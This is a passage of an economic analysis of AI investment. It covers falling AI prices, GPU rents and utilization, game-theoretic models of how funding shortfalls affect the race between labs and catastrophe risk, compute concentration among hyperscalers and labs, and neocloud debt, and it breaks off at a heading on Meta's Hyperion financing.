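Productivity statistics do not yet settle the question. EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, published in August 2026, discusses a rise in annual US productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2%. AI may now be contributing to the rise, but other causes may have started it.

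### When the price falls 13-fold a year

Companies could be right about how much people will use AI and still earn too little from it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of a new capability falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to market prices, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

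Revenue is price multiplied by usage. At a fixed level of capability, therefore,

revenue next year ÷ revenue this year = growth in usage ÷ 13

| Growth in usage over a year | Revenue from the same capability |
|---|---|
| 5-fold | falls by 62% |
| 13-fold | stays the same |
| 65-fold | grows fivefold |

Usage at Google has grown fast enough to pass this test, but only narrowly. Dubach (2026) reports in *Jevons Paradox in AI* that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, which is about 18-fold growth a year. If Google's prices fell 13-fold a year, its token revenue would have grown by only about 40% annually. Google also earns nothing directly from tokens used in free products. Dubach concludes that the extra usage from cheaper AI will not be enough on its own to pay for the buildout.

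Chip owners are better protected than this arithmetic suggests. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen about six times as fast as the price of compute. Much of the decline must therefore come from better models and software, which get more work out of the same chip. Suppose a GPU performs 1,000 tasks an hour and earns $3.33. A year later, new software lets it perform 13,000 an hour, each at a thirteenth of the old price. It still earns $3.33 an hour if customers want all 13,000. If they want only 5,000, it is busy 38% of the time and earns about $1.28, which just covers the $1.27 capital charge and leaves almost nothing for power or the building.

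### New capabilities and agents

Labs keep releasing better models, so they do not depend on selling a fixed capability. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models has risen severalfold a year, even as older capabilities became cheap. Lab revenue has grown fivefold a year over the same period. New capabilities and new customers have so far more than made up for falling prices, which is the best evidence for the view that demand will use what companies build.

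New users alone cannot sustain the growth in demand for long. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but the number of people limits how many more times it can double. Use by agents has no such limit, because they can work for hours without a person at the keyboard. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

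The supply of agents may grow faster than the work for them. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The US has about 100 million knowledge workers. If a fifth of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Fivefold growth would bring the labs only $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and prices are unlikely to stay at current levels.

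The quality of the models' work may also limit demand. When Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees. McKinsey reports that 39% of companies in its 2025 survey saw a measurable effect on profits, while 71% of organizations reported negative outcomes from deploying AI. Better models could fix some of these problems, but companies also cite a lack of skilled staff and internal resistance.

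### Figures that would refute the view

Wachter and Wachter's assumptions give a rough revenue target. After the first boom, the hyperscalers want about $1.67 trillion of capital. If that capital loses 25% of its value each year and investors require a 15% return, it has to earn about $670 billion a year after running costs. Labs with $1 trillion of revenue could supply much of that. If their revenue only doubled in 2027, to about $400 billion, that would fall short even if all of it went to the hyperscalers, and advertising and other cloud customers would have to make up the difference. Their revenue would have to grow about 3.4-fold that year just to equal the target.

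For a single GPU, the test for a glut combines rent and utilization. At $3.33 an hour, the GPU in the earlier example covers its power, its share of the building and a 10% return if it is busy about 57% of the time. Average utilization well below that, without higher rents, would be strong evidence of a glut. Rents below about $2 an hour on new chips would also be strong evidence, because even a fully used GPU would not cover those costs and the 10% return. Falling rents on old chips would be much weaker evidence, because they are normal even in a boom.

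A glut would be slow to show up in revenue from long contracts. Slower revenue growth could also mean that labs can't get enough computing to sell more, but a shortage would push up rents. If lab revenue grew more slowly than capacity for several quarters while rents on new chips fell, it would be very hard to defend the view that demand will use what companies build.

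## The view that less money would slow the race between labs

A lab that raises less money can buy less compute, and a long shortage of capital could force some labs to close or merge. Either outcome might slow the race. A lab with fewer competitors has less reason to fear that another will release first. If each lab has less compute, more capable models arrive later, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for them.

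These effects need not occur together. Suppose six labs have 10 units of compute each, and a fall in investment halves the total. All six might continue with 5 units each, or three might close while the other three keep 10 each. Economists have built several formal models of how AI developers trade speed against safety, and the models differ on which outcome is safer. In some, a loss of funding makes the race more dangerous.

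### Fewer competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for the safety work that lowers the risk of disaster.

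Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes this race more dangerous. The firms put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms that build it, but they still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm may as well try to win, because a rival's disaster would hurt it whether or not it had taken part.

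The effect of money also depends on the critical number. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. Above the critical number they also raise the risk that AGI is disastrous on arrival, but below it they lower that risk, because firms with few competitors use some of the extra money for safety. A funding cut works in reverse:

| Change | Arrival of AGI | Risk of disaster when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
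| Many firms, each with less | later | lower |
| Few firms, each with less | later | higher |
| Same total resources, fewer firms | later | lower |

A real shortage would probably mix these cases. Going from six labs with 10 units each to three labs with 10 units each is equivalent to two steps. Merging the six labs into three with 20 units each lowers the risk. Halving each lab's units then raises it if three is below the critical number. Overall, the risk could rise or fall. It is also hard to tell whether the number of labs today is above or below the critical number, because that depends on how much they value AGI and fear a disaster.

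An earlier paper by Polborn, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Loosening the restrictions costs nothing and makes the technology more powerful, but the most reckless player's choice sets the risk for everyone. With N players, the gain from a little more recklessness is proportional to (N − 1)/N², as each firm's spending was in the simple contest. Beyond two players, this gain shrinks as more are added, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. A single developer is the safest case, and two is the most reckless, provided that the prize is small relative to the loss from a catastrophe. In this model, a shortage of money that reduced five labs to two would increase the risk.

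The 2026 model covers caution that uses up resources, such as testing and monitoring, while the 2025 model covers caution that only makes a lab less competitive, such as giving its agents fewer permissions than customers want. Labs do both, so the number of competitors does not reliably predict safety unless only one remains.

### Less compute for each lab

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the four doublings from one-hour to 16-hour tasks would take 56 months instead of 28. The model assumes that better algorithms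 come from experiments that need compute. It would not apply if AI systems could improve their own algorithms fast enough to speed up progress without more chips.

Less compute also changes how much a lab spends on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses X_p units for performance and X_s for safety, then

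performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B are constants, α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Cutting both uses of compute to a fraction c of their old level multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ).

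Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a shortage halves the compute used for both safety and performance. If θ is 2, safety rises from 4 to about 5.7, which gives an 85% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, safety falls to about 3.4, which gives a 77% chance. Among identical developers, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, that is, if rising performance makes systems harder to secure faster than extra safety work can compensate.

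An investment reversal could also make compute cheaper. If lenders cut back because companies had built too many data centers, rents per GPU-hour would fall while labs had less money to pay them. Labs that still had cash could then buy more compute than before. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the research, concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better.

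Under the same model, an uneven shortage could be dangerous. A developer with an overwhelming advantage can be safe and still win, but a modest advantage can lower safety because developers that are behind may cut corners to catch up. Alphabet and Meta can pay for compute with money from their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely more on outside investment, so scarce capital would probably give Alphabet and Meta an advantage of uncertain size.

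### Prizes and shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how much faster labs go because they are competing. Its model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its compute to use for research that makes models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

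Powerful models add risk every month they are in use, and training stronger ones adds more. Safety research reduces both risks, and its results also make later models safer. Slower development therefore gives researchers more time to build up safety knowledge, but it also means more months of exposure to the risk from models in use.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the whole period, by more than a certain amount. Gan calls this amount a hurdle. For N racing labs it is

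hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three labs, r of 0.25%, κ of 7.5% and π of 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, and the contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. The discount rate is multiplied by three because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.

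A common rule that sets one research share for every lab would lower the hurdle to 0.25%. The rule counts the whole danger, and no lab can win the prize by going faster. The results are very different:

| | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving earlier | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
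| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are assumptions from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for US regulation, which offers them "for the sake of example." Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would use half their compute for research, which means the model is not evidence that real labs face a contest this strong. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest explains less of the difference.

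Losing a competitor matters a great deal in this model. Two racing labs use 11% of their compute for research, take about 28 months and have a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four labs use 95%, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months. Each lab keeps its own compute in these comparisons. If the two remaining labs bought the third lab's chips, they would probably take less than 28 months.

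A shortage that slows only one lab reduces the probability of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. When one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

### When compute grows more slowly

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The calculation below is this report's own and applies Gan's formula to slower growth, with labs still using 50% of their compute for research.

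Research speed in the model depends on the square root of compute, so doubling compute every six months doubles research capacity every 12. Labs finish the takeoff period once they have done a fixed total amount of research. Measured in months of work at the starting capacity, that total is

(2^(18/12) − 1) × 12 / ln 2 ≈ 32 months

The takeoff period would therefore last about 32 months if compute stopped growing. If compute doubled every 12 months, research capacity would double every 24, and the length T would satisfy

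(2^(T/24) − 1) × 24 / ln 2 ≈ 32

which gives about 22.5 months. Halving the growth rate of compute adds only a quarter to the takeoff period, because labs do much of the research with chips they already own when it begins.

The effect is much larger if AI progress is slower to begin with. Gan also considers a 36-month takeoff, which the same calculation lengthens to about 52 months if compute doubles every 12 months and to about 121 months if compute stops growing. A funding cut would therefore have the smallest effect in a fast takeoff, which is the scenario that most worries safety researchers.

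Gan's hazard equations also give a probability of catastrophe for each case. In the table below, the 33-month figure and the figures for slower compute growth are this report's calculations, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Growth of compute | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 50% | 22.5 months | 71% |
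| Stops | 50% | 32 months | 63% |
| Stops | 95% | 23 months | 77% |
| Doubles every 6 months, under a common rule | 5% | 33 months | 40% |

A halt in compute growth and a common rule of 5% delay the end of the takeoff period by about the same amount, but the rule reduces the danger much more because its delay comes earlier. Under the rule, compute keeps accumulating, so labs go slowly at first and then cross the more dangerous second half of the capability scale in about four months. If compute stops growing, they spend nearly eight months in that half.

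That advantage depends on Gan's assumption that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout. AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff is the most valuable, because more capable AI can then help with safety work. If so, a shortage of compute would be better than the table suggests. But Gan also assumes that having less total compute doesn't slow the growth of safety knowledge. A real shortage would probably slow safety research too, and so be worse than the table suggests.

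The fourth row shows what could happen if labs respond to the shortage. If compute stops growing and 50% of it goes to research, another month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by only about 4.5%, well below the 8.3% hurdle. Each lab would therefore gain by moving compute from customers to research, up to the 95% limit. The takeoff period would then last 23 months instead of 32, and the danger would be slightly greater than if compute had kept growing.

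If a shared rule makes labs pause while their compute keeps growing, they can go faster than before when the pause ends. Another of Gan's papers, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), analyzes this case and cites the AI Futures Project's warning that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff afterward. A shortage of chips avoids this problem, and a shortage of money leaves no stockpile of unused compute unless it follows a glut.

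### When two firms choose to pause

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed pace. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment.

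A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and fall at rate β as its rival's rises. The threshold moves at a fraction g of the firms' maximum speed. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or restraint |
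| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not permanent racing |

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen by slowing down on its own. If its rival always races, a firm that slows down gives up its lead for a short period of safety.

A funding cut can move the cutoffs, but how much this helps depends heavily on whether labs protect their safety budgets. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the threshold advances at half the firms' maximum speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.6 allows either outcome. If a shortage of compute lowers the maximum speed by a quarter while safety work continues at its old pace, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If safety work also slows by a quarter, the cutoffs are 0.375 and 0.75, and the firms could still end up racing.

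Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. If the threshold advances at half of full speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten this delay. A shortage of money would not shorten it, and might leave labs with less to spend on such access. Restraint can also fail if the firms start well above the threshold, because the leader may lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

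### Whether labs would still hurry

The main objection to the view that less money would slow the race is that a shortage that hits every lab equally would delay AI without giving any lab less reason to hurry. In Gan's contest, only the differences between arrival dates affect who wins. If every lab arrives four months later, arriving one month before the others still improves a lab's odds by just as much.

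*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives a starker version, in which the second player to deploy AGI gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would harm both players equally whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting. Players then deploy even when they expect the result to be bad on balance. Making the catastrophe worse does not deter them, and making compute scarcer would not either, as long as someone could still afford to deploy.

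Expensive credit could even make labs hurry more. Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. If a credit squeeze doubled it, the racing hurdle would rise from about 8.3% to 9% a month. Gan's figures imply that labs facing a hurdle that high would use more than three-quarters of their compute for research, up from half. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher discount rate also favors racing if the hazard grows as capability moves further above the threshold.

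The objection is weaker if investment falls because investors expect less profit from AI, since the prize is then smaller too. When Gan halves the prize's share of the industry's value, racing labs reduce research from 50% to about 8% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. By the same formula, the takeoff period would last about 29 months. So a fall in investment caused by disappointing revenue could slow the race considerably, while one caused by high interest rates might not. A lab or government that wants AGI for the power it would bring, as in Tan's model, would have little reason to slow down in either case.

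Labs short of money also cannot easily move most of their compute into research, because they need to serve customers to pay their bills. Gan's model leaves out revenue earned during the takeoff period. A lab that depends on sales is therefore unlikely to reach the 95% research share in the earlier table, though a lab with a rich parent company might come closer.

Going second may also be better than Tan assumes. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm that deploys early gains market share, but its rival learns from the experience whether the technology is safe. When testing before release is unreliable, firms may wait for someone else to go first, but a large first-mover advantage leads them to deploy too early. Scarce capital would strengthen the case for waiting if an expensive failure could bankrupt a lab, but it would weaken that case if investors gave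 their remaining money only to the leader.

Slower compute growth might do more good by helping an agreement last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to pause AI development while their compute continues to grow. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either country could advance if it broke the agreement, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the paper's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring cost after about 19 months, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

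If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time would not shrink in this way, and the countries could maintain the pause for longer at the same monitoring cost. They would still have to agree to it first. In Gan's model, it is also an equilibrium for both countries to race, and scarce compute alone would not move them out of it.

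## The view that less money would leave compute in fewer hands

When money is short, lenders turn away companies with weak balance sheets first. Companies with large profits from other businesses can still borrow, and can buy what the weaker companies are forced to sell. A fall in total spending could therefore leave a few companies with a larger share of the world's compute than they had during the boom.

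### Who owns compute and who uses it

Ownership of AI compute was already concentrated before credit tightened. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 25%, mostly in chips of its own design, and Chinese companies together had just over 5%. That leaves about 24% for neoclouds, SpaceX and everyone else. If the five largest owners bought half of that, their share would rise to about 83%. Their share has grown since 2024 while credit was easy, so the increase doesn't show what would happen if credit were scarce.

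Labs often don't own the compute they use. The table gives median estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | Compute used | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rents from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 from SpaceX |
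| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent company |

The ranges are wide enough that DeepMind, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, may have had more than OpenAI. Together the five labs used about 6.1 million, less than half of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

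Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab that relies on its rivals for compute. Its suppliers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, and SpaceX, which owns a competing lab. Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). OpenAI similarly relies on Microsoft, which is both an investor and a supplier. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

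### How the cost of borrowing decides who survives

*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares companies that rent the same Nvidia chips to the same customers but borrow at either 7% or 15%. On $10 billion of debt, the first rate means $700 million a year in interest and the second means $1.5 billion. CoreWeave pays about 7% on nearly all of its debt because most of its customers have top credit ratings, but investors now want returns of 15% to 16% on the ordinary bonds that fund its next data centers.

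The table applies the two rates to the rack from the earlier example, where each GPU costs about $55,600. It assumes that the owner borrows the full price, repays it in equal installments over five years, and keeps the chips busy all the time.

| | Borrowing at 7% | Borrowing at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| First-year interest on $10 billion | $700 million | $1.5 billion |
| Hardware cost per GPU-hour | $1.55 | $1.89 |
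| Hardware and power per GPU-hour | $1.72 | $2.06 |
| Present value of $1 billion a year for five years | $4.10 billion | $3.35 billion |

Both owners make money at $3.33 an hour, the rent SpaceX used in its prospectus. If rents fell to $1.90, the owner paying 7% would still make 18 cents an hour on each GPU, while the owner paying 15% would lose 16 cents. Ten billion dollars buys about 180,000 GPUs, so the second owner would lose roughly $250 million a year on a purchase of that size.

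An owner can carry such a loss until a loan falls due. Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that chips lose value faster than neoclouds repay the loans against them. Suppose a neocloud owes $6 billion on chips now worth $5 billion, and a new lender will advance 70% of their value. The neocloud can borrow $3.5 billion and has to find the remaining $2.5 billion elsewhere. Feeley cites a 57% fall in H100 rents between late 2023 and October 2025. But according to Epoch AI, GPU rents have since risen by about 30%, which makes old chips better collateral. A wave of defaults would be much more likely if rents fell again.

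A neocloud can also fail while rents are high. CoreWeave leases data centers for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter terms, as Parekh notes, so it has to find new customers several times over the life of a lease. Anthropic can leave its $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British neocloud, if a project in West Virginia runs late. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips online in August, out of nearly 500,000 planned. A neocloud that can't borrow builds late, and can then lose the customer whose payments were supposed to repay its debt.

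Even a solvent neocloud may do better to sell to a buyer with cheaper capital. In the table, the same five years of rent are worth $750 million more to a buyer whose capital costs 7% a year than to an owner whose capital costs 15%.

Lenders were already making this distinction in October 2026. *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's strategists expected the four largest hyperscalers to keep to their investment plans and lower-rated companies to limit theirs. OpenAI cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, while Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) quotes a Meta committee that wanted to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If large companies raise money early because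 they fear a shortage, they leave less for other companies.

クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) reports a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will struggle to stay independent. Elon Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among them, but his company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for GPUs and could gain from their failure.

### Why frontier models favor a few large labs

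Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why the market for the models themselves might also concentrate. Training a frontier model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, and serving each user is cheap by comparison, so the average cost per user falls as a lab gains users. One model can also write code, plan trips and check documents, so a lab that offers more products can spread the training cost further.

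A rough limit on the number of labs follows:

number of labs ≤ industry revenue after running costs ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier

If the industry has $120 billion left after running costs and each lab must spend $30 billion to keep up, the market can support four labs. If the money left over doubles but the required spending triples, it can support only two. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell in 2024 which of these amounts would grow faster. Since then, revenue at the leading labs has grown about fivefold a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 total. The number of labs the market can support has therefore probably been rising.

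If an investment reversal began with disappointing revenue, labs would quickly have less money to spare, because they have promised much of their spending in advance. Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon a total of at least $269 billion by 2036, however little compute it uses, according to figures in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If it spread each commitment evenly from the date of its S-1 filing, it would pay about $35 billion a year. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion at an annual rate. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

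Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could survive a bad year or two. Its further financing is less dependable. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion, but Zinner reports that Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore lose access to that part when sales are weak and it needs the money most.

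Over a longer period, a fall in investment might also lower the cost of staying at the frontier. A lab has to spend $30 billion partly because its competitors do. If they all cut back, a smaller lab could keep up for less, but it couldn't if Alphabet and Meta kept spending.

Korinek and Vipra also consider whether the market could tip toward one lab, as some digital platform markets did. Network effects are weaker for chatbots than for social networks, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. But a lab with better internal models can develop the next generation faster, which may widen its lead. In 2024, the evidence they could cite was modest, namely that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. By 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic was telling investors that it would lose to rivals unless AI could improve itself. If leads do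 widen in this way, a temporary advantage in compute could become hard to reverse.

Other evidence has also changed, some of it toward concentration and some away from it. Korinek and Vipra saw the rise of xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter. SpaceX has since taken over xAI and rented its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Korinek and Vipra also worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to stifle a competitor. OpenAI now also buys from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

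### Chips, clouds and labs

The SpaceX deal did not change who owns the chips, but it added a large seller to the cloud market and moved compute from one frontier lab to another. If SpaceX stopped developing models and rented Anthropic all the compute that SpaceXAI used in December 2025, the earlier table would have four labs instead of five, and Anthropic would have the most compute, with 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Compute would then be more concentrated among labs and less concentrated among cloud providers.

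| | Position now | What would increase concentration | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners | Five hyperscalers own 71% | They buy chips from failed neoclouds | Labs or new companies buy those chips |
| Cloud providers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest | Neoclouds close | SpaceX and others rent out spare capacity |
| Frontier labs | Five use about 38% of operating compute | A lab runs out of money | Cheap rents let smaller labs train models |

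The ranking of cloud providers comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta owns a lot of compute but has no cloud division, so a chip that moves from a neocloud to Meta may leave the rental market.

A fall in investment would most likely concentrate chip ownership, since the buyers with the cheapest funding are already the largest owners. Its effect on labs is harder to predict. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic could double a 20% share of world compute in two and a half years if their compute quadrupled annually while the world's tripled. That growth needs outside capital, and without it the compute might stay with Google and Meta, or with the many smaller users who now account for more than half of world compute.

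### Why the largest companies might not gain

The largest companies have taken on some of the financial risk of weaker ones. 徐 (2026), in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”*, describes a chain in which TeraWulf runs a data center, the startup Fluidstack leases it, and Alphabet backs part of Fluidstack's lease. Nvidia has promised to make up the shortfall if several other data centers lose value. If the tenants fail, Alphabet and Nvidia will have to pay on these guarantees. Tobias Adrian, an adviser at the International Monetary Fund, thinks one company's losses could spread quickly through such ties. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* makes a similar point about Nvidia's dependence on neoclouds.

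Hyperscalers would also lose on their stakes in labs. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock, and falling valuations would reverse such gains. The rating agency S&P has given Meta a negative outlook and puts both Amazon and Meta close to debt levels that could lead to a downgrade. These companies could still outlast most neoclouds, but they might have little cash for takeovers in the same year.

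New entrants could then buy capacity cheaply from bankrupt companies, as some buyers of telecom networks did after 2001. For example, a startup might buy two-year-old GPUs at 40% of their original price, borrowing at 15% and repaying the loan over the chips' remaining three years of life. Hardware and power would cost it about $1.28 per GPU-hour, compared with $1.72 for a new GPU financed at 7%. The real advantage is smaller because the older chips do less work per hour. The startup would also have to outbid large companies at auction, and they could afford to pay more for the same chips. Entrants therefore have their best chance when large companies are short of cash or would rather use their limited power supply for newer chips.

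A company that can't afford to train a frontier model can download an open-weight model and pay only to run it. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*. Open-weight models help competition among model suppliers much more than they spread out ownership of compute, because the chips that run them may still belong to a hyperscaler. Someone also has to fund the next open model. Meta could give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising, but a startup without such income might stop releasing its models if investors withdrew.

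### A slower race with fewer labs

A fall in investment could both concentrate compute in fewer labs and slow the race. Suppose five labs have 10 units of compute each and expect to double it within a year. Credit then becomes scarce, two labs close, and the other three divide the closed labs' chips equally and buy 10 new units between them. The industry ends the year with 60 units instead of 100, but each surviving lab has the 20 it expected and can train the models it had planned. Having fewer rivals may make the survivors more cautious, though some of the theoretical models in the previous section predict the opposite. If the three couldn't afford any new chips, they would have fewer than 17 units each, and more capable models would also arrive later.

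### What concentration would cost

Customers would probably pay more. In the earlier example, where computing costs 20 a unit to supply, five firms would charge about 37 and two would charge about 53. Customers' total gain, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, would be 36% lower with two firms. If each firm also has to spend 200 to develop a model, society comes out slightly ahead with two firms, because three fewer firms duplicate that work. But customers are still worse off, so the owners' gain is larger than society's.

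A cloud company that sells its own models could also charge rival labs more for compute, or serve them last during a shortage. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing the requirement in utility law that companies charge similar customers similar prices. They also point out that a company that makes both chips and models can avoid charging a markup at each stage, so breaking up such companies could raise some prices.

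Their concern about political power is more speculative. They argue that if AI could do any cognitive task, the companies controlling it would gain influence far beyond the economy. They do not model how this would happen, and the argument depends on AI becoming that capable. Less capable systems could still give their owners leverage, since a government that buys essential services from two suppliers would find it hard to ban either. But a few companies are easier to inspect than fifty. A government that wanted to control AI would also have fewer companies to take over.

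Having few suppliers also makes any single failure more damaging. Anthropic expects its payments to SpaceX to reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, compared with the roughly $1.9 billion a month it spent on compute from all suppliers in the second quarter of 2026. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial terms end, according to Zinner. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, but that was before the prospectus disclosed the full size of the deals, so the cost could now be higher.

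Anthropic has built software that moves work between four kinds of chips, which makes it easier to change suppliers, but this only helps if another supplier has spare capacity. A glut would leave plenty of idle compute to rent. But if credit became scarce while demand stayed strong, Anthropic might have to ask Google or Amazon for chips that they wanted for their own models.

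## Who bears the loss on data centers built with borrowed money

Outside investors and lenders are paying for many of the buildings that will house the hyperscalers' chips. If a building ends up worth less than its debt, the contracts determine how much of the loss falls on the tenant, the owners, the lenders and any company that guaranteed the loan. Meta or Alphabet could cover a large loss out of profits, but lenders who lost money might stop financing other projects, including sound ones, so a few bad data centers could lead to a much wider cut in spending.

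### How Meta financed Hyperion

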